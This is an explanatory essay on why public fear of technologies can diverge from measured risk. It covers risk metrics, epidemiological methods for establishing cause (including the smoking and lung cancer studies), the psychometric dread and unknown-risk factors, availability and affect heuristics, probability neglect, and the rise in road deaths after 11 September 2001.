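# Why public fear of a technology can exceed its measured risk, and how tobacco-funded research shaped beliefs about risk

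## What does it mean to say that fear exceeds risk?

Risk perception is the branch of psychology that studies how people judge what could hurt them, how badly, and how likely that is. Much of the field grew out of a disagreement between the public and the specialists who assess hazards for governments. The specialists mostly rank hazards by expected deaths, but when psychologists began asking the public in the 1970s, people ranked them differently. Nuclear power and chemical waste frightened people more than the specialists thought reasonable, and some everyday dangers frightened them less.

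When public fear of a technology exceeds its measured risk, whether the public is mistaken depends on what the risk and fear figures count, and both are harder to interpret than they look. Industries whose products worry people have often concluded that the public is wrong. Cigarette companies did so about second-hand smoke, the tobacco smoke that non-smokers breathe in, and for decades they also paid for research on the disputed risks.

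### Hazard and risk

A hazard is anything that can cause harm, however unlikely that harm is. Risk also takes the likelihood into account. Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, in *Hazard and Risk*, gives the example of a puddle on the floor. With a barrier around it, the puddle is still a hazard because the water is just as slippery, but hardly anyone will fall. Britain's product safety office, OPSS, also includes severity, treating risk as dependent on both the level of the hazard and the likelihood of harm. Epidemiologists often use "risk" for the probability alone, according to HealthKnowledge's public health textbook *Risk and hazard*. The broader sense suits a discussion of fear because people care how bad a harm is as well as how likely it is. Measured risk is therefore an estimate of a harm's likelihood and severity, based on counts of deaths and injuries, epidemiology or engineering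 analysis. Perceived risk is how dangerous people judge something to be.

Confusing hazard with risk can be enough to start a scare. The World Health Organization's cancer agency puts processed meat in the same category as tobacco smoking and asbestos. WHO's *Carcinogenicity of the consumption of red meat and processed meat* explains that the category reflects how strong the evidence is that something causes cancer, not how dangerous it is. The agency is confident that processed meat causes some bowel cancer, but tobacco causes far more cancer.

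### Counting harm

The simplest measure of risk is the number of deaths per unit of something, and the choice of unit can reverse a conclusion. The psychologist Paul Slovic, in *The Risk Game*, lists nine such measures, including deaths per million people, per facility and per ton of chemical produced. Between 1950 and 1970 coal mines became much safer per ton of coal but slightly more dangerous per miner. Baruch Fischhoff, in *Risk*, a guide for the US National Research Council, traces the difference to productivity. If a thousand miners with better machines dig three times as much coal and the same number of them die, deaths per ton fall by two-thirds while each miner's chance of dying stays the same. A government that needs a fixed amount of coal has reason to prefer the figure per ton, while a union leader has reason to prefer the figure per miner. Similarly, deaths per unit of electricity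 is a sensible measure for a country that must generate a given amount, but less useful to somebody who lives beside a power station.

Flying is the familiar case of fear exceeding risk. The statistician Arnold Barnett, in *Measure for Measure*, found that newspapers, Boeing and the US National Transportation Safety Board used different measures of risk, including fatal accidents per million departures and passenger deaths per 100 million passenger miles. The most quoted figures are 0.6 deaths per billion miles by air and 24 by road. Evans, Frick and Schwing, in *Is it safer to fly or drive?*, object that the airline figure counts only passenger deaths, per passenger mile, while the road figure counts everyone killed, per vehicle mile. People who drive instead of flying also mostly use rural Interstate highways rather than average roads, and some drivers are far safer than others.

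Measuring risk per trip instead of per kilometre can reverse which form of travel looks safer. An undated table in *How safe is flying?*, on the blog Learning from Dogs, gives 0.05 deaths per billion kilometres by air and 3.1 by car, but 117 deaths per billion journeys by air and 40 by car. A blog is a weak source, but the two sets of figures are plausible together, since they imply an average flight of about 2,300 kilometres and an average car trip of about 13. The figure per kilometre is the relevant one for someone deciding how to cross a continent, because the figure per journey compares long flights with short drives.

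Choosing a measure also involves judging which deaths matter more. Measuring lost life expectancy gives more weight to a young person's death than to an old person's, while a plain count treats them alike. Fischhoff notes that averaging deaths over years treats a technology that kills a few people every year the same as one that is harmless for decades and then kills hundreds in a day.

Some technologies have had too few accidents to estimate their risk by counting. Engineers then estimate it by drawing a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that would have to occur for an accident to happen. They assign a probability to each failure and combine the probabilities. If a pump breaks down once in a hundred years, and its backup fails one time in a thousand, both should fail together about once in 100,000 years. That holds only if the failures are independent, and one flood can disable both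 pumps. Fischhoff calls the overall estimates from fault trees "typically quite imprecise".

### Absolute and relative risk

Suppose a disease strikes 1 in 100,000 non-users of a certain product each year, and 2 in 100,000 users. Those two numbers are absolute risks. An absolute risk is the chance that a person in a given group suffers the harm over a stated period. The relative risk is the risk in the exposed group divided by the risk in the unexposed group. Here it is 2. A newspaper can truthfully print that the product doubles the risk, or that it adds one case a year for every 100,000 users.

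A real doubling of risk can add few cases. The Guttmacher Institute, which researches reproductive health, reported 37 to 41 blood clots per 100,000 woman-years on "third-generation" contraceptive pills, against 20 to 23 on pills containing the hormone levonorgestrel. After adjustment for age, the risk was 1.9 times as high, but the difference was fewer than 20 extra cases per 100,000 women a year. Smoking adds much more risk. *Smoking and Lung Cancer* (Burney, 1959) gave lung cancer death rates from a study that followed smokers and non-smokers over time. Per 100,000 people, the rates were 7 for non-smokers, 47 for light smokers, 86 for moderate smokers and 166 for those who smoked more than 25 cigarettes a day. The heaviest smokers' death rate was about 24 times that of non-smokers, a difference of 159 deaths per 100,000.

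Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, tested how readers interpret a percentage change in risk without the underlying figures. Working with BBC News, they published two versions of a story linking mushrooms to a lower chance of mild cognitive impairment. One gave the reduction as 50 per cent, and the other as a fall from 19 in 100 to 9 in 100. Of the 1,093 people who then answered a survey, those who had seen only the percentage made median guesses of 17 and 9 in 100, surprisingly close to the true figures. But individuals were often far out, with a median error of 11 points on the higher risk and 6 on the lower, against zero for readers who had seen the absolute figures. The comparison is a little unfair, since one group was guessing and the other only remembering. But four-fifths of the volunteers had degrees, and a less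 educated sample might well have guessed worse. In an earlier experiment that the paper reviews, 94 per cent of doctors called a drug effective when they saw the relative cut in deaths, compared with 68 per cent when they saw the same cut as 2 percentage points.

### How researchers establish a cause

Death counts are enough to measure the risk of plane crashes, because the cause of death is clear. Lung cancer has several possible causes, and a patient's tumour does not show which one produced it. *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) describes two main suspected causes of the disease's rise in Britain, tobacco and air pollution from cars, tarred roads and coal fires. Both had increased over the same decades as lung cancer, so the trends alone could only suggest a cause.

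Epidemiologists have two main ways of doing better. In a cohort study, they recruit people who do not have the disease, record who is exposed to the suspected cause, and count the new cases in each group over time. This gives the absolute and relative risks directly, but it can take decades. In a case-control study, they find people who already have the disease and comparable people who do not, and ask both groups about their past exposure. Doll and Hill did this with about 1,500 lung cancer patients and a similar number of other patients from the same hospitals, and found that cigarette smokers, especially heavy smokers, were more common among the cancer patients.

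Suppose that 90 of 100 lung cancer patients smoke, as do 60 of 100 other patients. The odds of being a smoker are 90 to 10, or 9, in the first group and 60 to 40, or 1.5, in the second, so the odds ratio is 9 divided by 1.5, or 6. We can't calculate from this sample what share of smokers get lung cancer, because the researchers chose how many patients of each kind to recruit. But the odds ratio is close to the relative risk when a disease affects about 5 per cent of people or fewer, according to Oregon State University's *Introduction to 2 x 2 Tables, Epidemiologic Study Design*.

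Both designs are open to confounding, which happens when people exposed to the suspected cause also differ in something else that affects the disease, so the study mixes the two effects. In Japan, for example, coffee drinkers tend to smoke, so a raw comparison would make coffee look like a cause of lung cancer. *Coffee Consumption and Lung Cancer Risk* (2018) found no significant link overall after adjusting for smoking. A link remained among heavy smokers, which the researchers suspected was due to incomplete adjustment.

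Random assignment removes the problem because chance alone decides who is exposed, but no one could do that with cigarettes. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, the statistician Ronald Fisher (1958) pointed out that it would mean compelling a thousand teenagers to smoke thirty a day. He argued that if smoking and cancer go together, smoking may cause cancer, early cancer may cause smoking, or something else may cause both. He favoured the last explanation and proposed that a genetic make-up inclined people both to smoke and to develop cancer. He also objected to a publicity campaign that would "plant fear in the minds of perhaps a hundred million smokers" before the science was certain. This early claim that fear of smoking exceeded the evidence was wrong.

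Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959, reprinted 2009), answered that the association was too strong for a hidden factor to explain. The reasoning takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose that smoking does nothing, and that a hidden trait X multiplies the risk of lung cancer by r. If a share p₁ of smokers and a share p₀ of non-smokers have the trait, smokers will appear to run a relative risk of

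(1 + p₁(r − 1)) / (1 + p₀(r − 1)).

When X is more common among smokers, this fraction cannot exceed r or p₁/p₀. The observed relative risk was about 9 for smokers in general and about 60 for heavy smokers. To account for a relative risk of 9, X would have to multiply the risk at least ninefold and be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. For X to account for a relative risk of 60, no more than one non-smoker in 60 could have it, even if every heavy smoker did. No one had found or suggested such a trait.

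This is why epidemiologists look at relative risk when asking whether something is a cause, as Zwahlen (2009) remarks in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, even though absolute risk is usually more useful to a person deciding what to do. It also means weak associations are much easier to dispute, because a confounder that could not explain a ninefold risk might easily explain a 20% increase.

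### Measuring fear

Researchers measure perceived risk with surveys. Some ask people to rate how risky something is on a scale, and others ask them to rank activities from most to least dangerous. Ratings and rankings don't estimate the number of deaths, so if someone rates nuclear power 80 out of 100 and driving 50, a researcher can check the order against the statistics but not the size of the gap.

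Other surveys ask people to estimate numbers. In one that Slovic describes, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) told college students and members of the League of Women Voters how many people die each year from one cause, then asked them to judge the frequency of 41 causes of death. Such estimates can be compared directly with official counts, but they are distorted because people who are unsure tend to give answers nearer the middle of a scale. In the BBC experiment, people who had just read "9 in 100" remembered 10.4 on average, and those who had just read "50 per cent" remembered 39. When people overestimate rare dangers in a survey, their answers may therefore reflect some uncertainty about numbers as well as fear.

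### Where a gap comes from

When perceived and measured risk disagree, there are three possible explanations, and more than one can be true at once.

The fear may rest on a mistake that better information could correct. For example, someone may read that bacon is in the same cancer category as tobacco and wrongly conclude that bacon is as deadly.

The measured risk may be wrong. A fault tree can leave out a cause of failure, such as a flood. A study with few subjects can easily miss a real harm, and Fischhoff points out that research programmes that test many chemicals on small samples accept missing more real harms in exchange for fewer false alarms. He expects a risk estimate to be sounder when both sides of a dispute scrutinise it, and unbalanced when only one side has the resources to keep doing so.

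People may instead be judging something other than expected deaths. Slovic asks whether 50 deaths in one plane crash are equivalent to 50 in separate car accidents, and whether a danger imposed on a child is worse than one an adult accepts. Someone who knows the death tolls can still think these cases differ. Surveys find that lack of control and the prospect of catastrophe, parts of what psychologists call dread, strongly influence the public's judgements of risk but have little influence on experts'. Fischhoff adds that people may sensibly worry about a risk they know is small because it sets a precedent, will grow if nobody checks it, or is one they can do something about.

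Slovic goes further and denies that "real risk" exists, since people choose every measure of it. That seems too strong. The choice of denominator can change whether planes or cars rank as riskier because planes carry people farther on each trip. But it is hard to think of a reasonable denominator that would make the risk for Burney's heavy smokers equal to that for the non-smokers.

Public fear can also fall short of measured risk. By Slovic's account, most of the US Environmental Protection Agency's budget in the 1990s went to hazardous waste, largely because the public thought it the country's most serious environmental threat, while experts were more worried than the public about indoor air pollution. The public showed relatively little concern about floods, hurricanes and earthquakes, or demand for protection from them. With smoking, the direction of the gap depends on how the question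 is asked. According to the research reviewed in *Perceptions of health risks of cigarette smoking* (2017), people overestimate the absolute risk, but smokers underestimate how many times greater their risk of lung cancer is than a non-smoker's.

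## Why do some hazards frighten people more than their death tolls suggest?

The American engineer Chauncey Starr made an early attempt to explain why people tolerate some dangers and resist others. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he used accident statistics and economic data to infer which risks people found acceptable, rather than asking them what they feared. He assumed that society had already reached roughly the best balance between the risks and benefits of each activity by trial and error. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, summarises his two main conclusions. The risk people accept rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so they accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. They also accept about a thousand times as much risk from a voluntary activity, such as skiing, as from an involuntary hazard,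 such as food preservatives, that brings the same benefit.

If Starr was right, a chemical plant frightens its neighbours more than its death toll suggests because they never chose to live with it. His explanation is plausible, but his method cannot establish it, because past behaviour reveals which risks people accept only if they knew about the risks and could have refused them. Millions of people took up smoking before researchers had shown that it caused lung cancer, so their choice does not show that they would have accepted the danger.

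For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues gave a questionnaire about 30 activities and technologies to 76 people in Oregon, who were members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their husbands. Fox-Glassman and Weber copied the questionnaire as closely as they could for *What makes risk acceptable* (2016), and their instructions show how it worked. Some people judged only the benefits of the items and others only the risks. Those judging risk ranked the items, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a 20 meant twice as risky as a 10. They were asked to consider the risk of dying, including less obvious deaths such as those of the miners who dig coal for power stations. Everyone then said whether each item was safe enough and, if not, how many times safer it should be.

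Respondents thought most of the activities were too risky. They would accept more risk where they saw more benefit, which supports part of Starr's account. But the risk they would accept also seemed to depend on familiarity, control, the potential for catastrophe, fairness and how well people understood the danger, as well as on voluntariness.

### From nine scales to two factors

The last part of the questionnaire asked people to rate each hazard from 1 to 7 on nine scales. Six covered how voluntary the risk is, how soon the harm follows, how well the people exposed understand the danger, how well scientists understand it, how much personal skill or care can prevent the harm, and how new the danger is. The other three covered whether the hazard kills people one at a time or in large numbers, how likely a mishap is to be fatal, and whether people can think about the hazard calmly or dread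 it "on the level of a gut reaction".

Each person rated 30 hazards on nine scales, for a total of 270 ratings. To find a pattern, the researchers averaged the ratings across people, which left a table with one row per hazard and one column per scale. They then correlated each scale with every other, making 36 pairs. Many of the scales were correlated. For example, hazards that people rated as voluntary tended to be rated as controllable and well understood too.

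Factor analysis is a way of finding a few underlying quantities, called factors, that would produce correlations like these. With two factors and ratings adjusted to have an average of zero, the model is

rating of hazard i on scale j ≈ aⱼFᵢ + bⱼGᵢ,

where Fᵢ and Gᵢ are the hazard's scores on the two factors, and aⱼ and bⱼ, the "loadings", measure how closely scale j follows each of them. The calculation picks the first factor to account for as much of the variation as possible, and the second to account for as much as possible of what remains. It then rotates the two axes until each scale loads heavily on one factor and lightly on the other, which makes them easier to interpret. The researchers name the factors after seeing which scales load on them.

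In the 1978 study, one factor, called dread risk, combined the prospect of catastrophe, near-certain death and the gut reaction of dread. The other, unknown risk, covered hazards that were new, involuntary, delayed in their effects and poorly understood by scientists or by the people exposed. Nuclear power and X-rays show what the scales add to a death count. Both involve radiation, but respondents thought nuclear power was much riskier. They described it as involuntary, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic and fatal, and gave X-rays much milder ratings on most of the same scales.

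Slovic and his colleagues later repeated the exercise with 90 hazards and 18 scales. *Perception of Risk Posed by Extreme Events* (Slovic and Weber, 2002) reproduces the resulting map, which Slovic had made well known in *Perception of Risk* (1987). Nuclear weapons and nuclear power score highest on dread, while chemical and genetic technologies score highest on the unknown factor. People saw microwave ovens and water chlorination as unfamiliar but not dreadful, large dams and nerve gas as dreadful but fairly well understood, and bicycles and power mowers as neither dreadful nor unfamiliar. A hazard's dread score best predicted the public's attitude. The higher the score, the riskier people thought the hazard was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

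The word "dread" covers slightly different things in different studies. Involuntariness was part of the unknown factor in 1978, but in the later map it was part of dread, along with lack of control and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. The factors depend on which hazards and scales the researchers put into the questionnaire, and they show only that certain descriptions go together, not that any of them causes fear.

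### How the public and the experts ranked nuclear power

To compare the public with specialists, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979) gave the 30 items to more groups. *Rating the Risks* reports rankings, with 1 as the most risky, by the League members, college students, experts in risk assessment, and the Active Club, an association of business and professional people.

| | League of Women Voters | Students | Active Club | Experts |
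|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Police work | 8 | 8 | 7 | 17 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Non-nuclear electric power | 18 | 19 | 19 | 9 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |
| Correlation with annual deaths | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.92 |

The bottom row covers the 25 items for which the researchers could find technical estimates of annual deaths. Squaring each correlation gives the share of the variation in average ratings that annual deaths account for, which is about 85 per cent for the experts and between 25 and 38 per cent for the lay groups. The experts seemed to treat risk as meaning annual deaths, and none of the nine characteristics predicted their judgements.

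The public disagreed with the experts about nuclear power mainly because of what it expected in a bad year. Researchers asked people how many deaths each activity would cause in an average year, and how many times higher the figure would be in a disastrous one. For nuclear power, almost 40 per cent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year was disastrous, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The US government's Reactor Safety Study had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2,000,000 to 1 against it in a year with 100 reactors running. That averages less than 0.002 deaths a year, so such an accident adds almost nothing to the expected death toll, even though it dominates the public's picture of nuclear power.

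The public's figures look far too high, but the official ones were also uncertain. They counted prompt deaths, which exclude later cancers. The study also calculated its odds largely from fault trees, and in 1978 a review group that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed concluded that the study had understated the uncertainty in its results.

The evidence about experts is weaker than the correlation suggests. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg noted in *The Allegedly Simple Structure of Experts' Risk Perception* (2002) that the group had only 15 members, from a wide range of professions, so few of them could have been specialists in most of the 30 hazards. The instructions to consider the risk of dying may also have led people who work with mortality figures to try to recall them. That makes it hard to conclude that experts in general define risk as deaths. But the instructions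 don't explain why lay people who received them gave such different answers.

### What averages leave out

Averaging people's ratings can make a theory of fear look more accurate than it is. *Rating the Risks* reports that four measures closely predicted the League members' and students' risk judgements, with a correlation of 0.95. The measures were the groups' own estimates of deaths in normal and in disastrous years, and their ratings of dread and lethality. The correlation is between the average ratings of hazards, and Sjöberg objected that averaging hides most of the disagreement between people.

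Averaging ratings across people can greatly strengthen the correlation between dread and perceived risk. Suppose each person's rating of a hazard is the sum of a component everyone shares and a personal one with three times the variance. Suppose also that the shared components of dread and perceived risk match exactly, while the personal components are unrelated. The correlation between individual ratings of dread and risk is then 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. Averaging over 100 people divides the personal variance by 100, which raises the correlation to 1/(1 + 0.03), or 0.97. In the same data, dread therefore explains 6 per cent of the variance in individual ratings of risk and 94 per cent of the variance in average ratings. Sjöberg estimated in *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000) that the psychometric model explains only around 20 per cent of the variance in raw ratings.

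Slovic and colleagues used data from 95 lay respondents to check whether the people who dreaded a given hazard more also thought it riskier. Across the 30 hazards, average dread and average perceived risk had a correlation of 0.68. Within a single hazard, the mean correlation between individuals' dread and perceived risk was only 0.19. It was 0.24 for nuclear power and 0.07 for bicycles. The expected severity of an accident correlated somewhat more strongly with perceived risk, at 0.71 across hazards, 0.26 within them and 0.37 for nuclear power. They called this "modest support" for applying the theory to individuals.

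Low correlations were likely here even if the theory is sound. One careless answer barely affects an average but can distort an individual's data. And if nearly everyone dreads nuclear power, the dread scale varies too little to correlate with anything. Slovic and colleagues describe a study of nuclear power in which Gardner and colleagues (1982) tried to avoid this second problem by recruiting people with very different opinions, including nuclear engineers and members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group. Among 367 respondents, they found many of the same relationships that others had found across hazards.

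Comparing hazards helps explain why nuclear power frightens the public more than bicycles do, and dread accounts for that difference fairly well. Dread explains much less about why one neighbour fears the reactor and another doesn't, which requires comparing people.

Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in August 2013. They recruited 83 Americans online and dropped eight who had clearly not read the instructions. Handguns had the highest average risk score, 77, and nuclear power the second highest, 64. Smoking scored 56, motor vehicles 50 and vaccinations 20. The order had hardly changed since the 1970s, and the same two factors explained it, but dread had more influence than before and depended more on how involuntary and uncontrollable a risk seemed.

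Individuals did not agree closely, however. The coefficient of concordance, which is 0 when people's rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical, was only 0.37 for risk. Some of the answers are also difficult to believe. The people who had rated risk wanted skiing to be 12 times safer, motor vehicles about eight times safer and nuclear power 2.5 times safer. Probably few of them meant the skiing figure, so the motor vehicle figure may not show that they took road deaths seriously.

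In *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, Sokolowska and Rey (2025) had 382 people rate 24 hazards, nine of them related to newer worries such as global warming and fake news. The averaged ratings again reduced to two factors, dread and unknown risk, but individual ratings gave these factors only modest support. The study thus reproduced both the original result and the main objection to it in a much larger sample.

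Some features of a hazard may matter less than they seem to because they overlap with others. Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, used regression on the averaged ratings of 84 of the hazards in the larger study to estimate the influence of each feature while holding the others constant. Voluntariness had almost no effect on either dread or perceived risk, although it had looked important on its own. They suggest that it stands in for other things, such as fairness or personal benefit. If so, Starr noticed a real pattern but may have misread its cause. A skier chooses the danger and also gets the enjoyment, while someone living beside a factory may have no choice and get no benefit.

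Their results also show that people take death tolls into account when judging risk. When the number of deaths that respondents expected in a normal year rose by one standard deviation, perceived risk rose by 0.37 of a standard deviation, more than for any other feature except the threat to future generations. Dread rose by only 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. A company or regulator could therefore make a technology safer, and convince people that it was safer, without making them dread it less. Because these features overlap, however, the separate estimates are less certain than the overall fit.

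The questionnaires may also have suggested some of the concerns that people reported. When Earle and Lindell, whose work Slovic and colleagues review, asked open-ended questions about hazardous industrial facilities, nobody mentioned future generations, the feature with the largest influence on perceived risk in Gregory and Mendelsohn's analysis. People may care about their descendants when asked, even if that concern added little to their fear beforehand.

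### Availability

The rating studies describe which hazards people fear, but not how they form those judgements. One influential explanation, proposed by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1973, is that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This shortcut, called the availability heuristic, generally works because common events are easier to remember. It misleads when something else, such as vivid news coverage, makes an event memorable.

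The survey of causes of death mentioned in the previous section tested this idea. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) first gave 106 pairs of causes of death to 111 students and 77 League members, who picked the more common cause in each pair and estimated how many times more common it was. They usually got the order right when one cause was at least twice as common as the other, but there were striking exceptions. Strokes killed 85 per cent more Americans than all accidents combined, yet only 20 per cent of the students and 23 per cent of the League members chose strokes. Asthma killed about 20 times as many people as tornadoes, but only 42 per cent of the students chose asthma. Two-thirds of the students wrongly thought that homicide was more common than suicide.

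To check whether people are simply bad at estimating ratios, the researchers gave other students the same task with English words and with occupations, for which official counts were also available. These students did better. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between the average estimated ratio and the true one was 0.90 for words and 0.81 for occupations, against 0.69 for causes of death. We meet thousands of words a day and very few deaths, so lack of practice may account for some of the difference. The researchers suspected that the deaths we do hear about are also a biased sample.

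They then asked 74 more people to estimate how many people die from each cause every year. The participants overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, as people tend to when they are unsure. Those first told that motor vehicles kill 50,000 people a year generally gave higher estimates than those first told that electrocution kills 1,000.

Even after allowing for that general tendency, and compared with other causes of similar frequency, people overestimated deaths from accidents, floods, tornadoes, cancer, and pregnancy and childbirth, and underestimated deaths from diabetes, heart disease, asthma and tuberculosis. The two groups made nearly the same errors, with a correlation of 0.91, which suggests a common source.

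One possible explanation for the errors was newspaper coverage. The researchers counted the deaths reported in the Eugene *Register-Guard* on 184 days in 1975. The paper reported 278 homicides and 29 suicides, although suicide was the more common cause of death. It also reported 36 deaths from tornadoes, one from asthma, and none from diabetes or breast cancer. How often the paper reported a cause predicted the errors better than any other single measure the researchers tried, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.59 in the two groups. People also tended to overestimate deaths from causes that kill many at once.

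A correlation of that size means that newspaper coverage accounted for about a third of the variation in the errors. The coverage may not have caused them, since editors may report the same deaths that readers would find memorable anyway. The researchers also explained the likely sources of bias to another group and told them to avoid it, but the group could not correct its estimates.

Availability explains mistaken estimates of deaths better than it explains fear. On a logarithmic scale, people's average estimates of deaths correlated closely with the true figures, at about 0.9, so they had a reasonable idea of which causes were common and which were rare. Slovic and colleagues found that lay people's estimates of annual deaths were fairly close to the technical figures, but that their judgements of risk differed from their own estimates. A mistaken death toll can't fully explain why someone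 who thinks nuclear power kills few people in a normal year still ranks it as the greatest risk. They may be imagining a disaster, or responding to a general feeling about the technology.

### Affect

Psychologists use "affect" to mean a feeling, often faint, that something is good or bad. The affect heuristic is the habit of using that overall feeling to judge both the risk and the benefit of something, which takes less effort than working through the evidence on each.

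People often see little benefit in activities they think are dangerous, and often think highly beneficial activities are safe. In reality, risk and benefit should, if anything, rise together, because people tend to ban or abandon activities that are very dangerous and of little use. Alhakami and Slovic (1994) found that the inverse relationship in people's judgments depended on whether they liked the activity. People tended to judge an activity they liked as high in benefit and low in risk, and one they disliked as the opposite.

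Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, pointed out that people might instead deliberately weigh the good against the bad and report the balance, whether they are asked about risk or benefit. To separate the two explanations, they put people under time pressure. Hurrying people should weaken the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit if it depends on careful weighing, which takes time, but strengthen it if it comes from a quick feeling.

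Researchers asked 54 first-year psychology students in Western Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars, cigarettes and nuclear power plants. About half had 5.2 seconds for each rating, and the others had no time limit. The researchers calculated the correlation between each student's risk and benefit ratings, leaving out cigarettes and solar power because their extreme ratings could have dominated the result. The average correlation was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it.

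The difference is in the direction the affect heuristic predicts, but the evidence is weak. It fell just short of the conventional level of significance, even on a test that counted only a change in the predicted direction. The time limit was also mild. Students with the clock took about 4.4 seconds per risk rating, and the others took about 5.5. A second comparison looked more impressive. For 19 of the 23 items, the tendency to rate more beneficial items as less risky was stronger among the hurried students. For alcohol, the correlation between perceived benefit and perceived risk was −0.71 with the clock and 0.07 without.

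In their second experiment, the researchers tested the idea more directly by giving people information designed to make a technology such as nuclear power seem better or worse overall. If a single feeling governs judgements of both risk and benefit, learning that a technology is very useful should make it seem safer, even though its usefulness has no bearing on how many people it kills. The researchers found this effect, and they also found that information about higher risk lowered judgements of benefit.

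Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated this experiment in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, using two larger samples and a stricter analysis. They again found a strong inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit for three technologies, but telling people that a technology had few benefits did not make them think it riskier. It should have done so if one feeling governed both judgements, so the simple version of the theory needs some revision.

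Reasoning without emotion may also explain part of the effect. A person who reads that a technology is extremely useful, and knows nothing else about it, could infer that regulators and engineers have taken care over it and conclude that it is probably safer. The experiments show that information about benefits can change how people judge risk, but they don't show that this happens only through emotion.

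Perceived risk and perceived benefit are not inversely related in every data set. Finucane and colleagues cite the 1978 study as an example of the inverse relationship, while Slovic and colleagues, summarising such surveys, report little systematic relationship across hazards. Study design may explain some of the disagreement. In the 1978 study and Fox-Glassman and Weber's version of it, different people judged the risks and the benefits, so one person's liking for a technology could not affect both ratings. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that nuclear power had the second-highest risk score but a benefit score of 58, above the average of 42. When Sokolowska and Rey had the same people rate both, they found a very strong inverse relationship.

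People may also differ in how they relate risk to benefit. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which Tiemann and Tiemann (1983) sorted respondents by their patterns of answers. One group saw some activities as both risky and highly beneficial, and other activities as neither. A second group consistently judged highly beneficial activities to be low in risk. The affect heuristic describes the second group well but may describe the first poorly.

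### Neglect of probability

A strong feeling about an outcome can also make people overlook how likely it is. In *Affect Risk and Decision Making*, Slovic and colleagues (2005) suggest that people use their feelings as a cue for probability as well as for risk and benefit. Someone picturing a plane crash may feel much the same whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in ten million, because the picture is the same.

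In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee tested whether people are less sensitive to probability when an outcome is emotional. They asked some people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock in an imagined experiment, and others how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. For the $20 loss, the median payment was $1 when the chance was 1 per cent and $18 when it was 99 per cent, roughly in line with the odds. For the shock, the median was $7 at 1 per cent and $10 at 99 per cent, so people would pay less than one and a half times as much to avoid a shock that was 99 times as likely.

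This looks like a small-scale version of the public's reaction to a very unlikely reactor accident. But the amounts were hypothetical, and the two outcomes differ in more than how much emotion they provoke. A $20 loss is already in dollars, so anyone can multiply it by the odds. An electric shock has no obvious price, and people who have to invent one might well give probability too little weight even if the shock stirred no emotion in them.

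In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein tried to vary the emotion while keeping the type of harm the same. He asked law students how much they would pay to remove arsenic from drinking water that carried a cancer risk of either one in a million or one in 100,000. Some read a plain description, and others read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful. With the plain description, the average answer rose from about $71 for the smaller risk to about $194 for the larger. With the vivid one, it rose from about $133 to about $241. Removing a risk ten times as great should have been worth something like ten times as much, but students would pay less than three times as much after the plain description and less than twice as much after the vivid one.

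Emotion seems to have increased what people would pay to avoid a risk most when the risk was smaller, as Sunstein's argument predicts. But people given the plain description were also very insensitive to probability, so emotion cannot be the whole cause. Few people have a feel for the difference between one in a million and one in 100,000.

"Probability neglect" is a slightly misleading name for these results, because people did respond to the odds, but far less than they should have if they cared about the average outcome. The effect on public fear is still similar to that of ignoring the odds. When engineers make a rare but horrible cause of death ten times rarer, most of the fear remains.

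### Driving instead of flying

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, researchers could study whether fear of a rare disaster changes people's behaviour, and whether that change causes further deaths. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer reasoned that if Americans drove instead of flying, more of them would die on the roads. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), he noted that air travel in the last three months of 2001 was between 12 and 20 per cent lower than a year earlier, while driving had increased, especially on rural Interstate highways, where people tend to make long journeys. He compared fatal crashes in those months with the average for the same months in the previous five years, and estimated that about 350 more people had died than usual, which is more than died aboard the four hijacked planes.

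Gigerenzer later extended the comparison to a full year, and in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006) he estimated about 1,500 extra road deaths. *Driving Fatalities after 9/11* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2009) used a statistical model that allowed for other influences on road deaths, and estimated 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001 and as many as 2,300 in all. Its monthly figure is nearly as large as Gigerenzer's earlier figure for a whole quarter, which shows how much the estimates depend on assumptions about what would have happened without the attacks.

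No one can observe how many people would have died on American roads without the September 11 attacks. Roughly 42,000 people died there in 2001, so 1,500 extra deaths would be an increase of less than 4 per cent. Changes in the economy, the weather or petrol prices can shift the total by similar amounts. People also flew less for reasons other than fear, including cancelled flights, longer airport queues and a recession that had begun that March.

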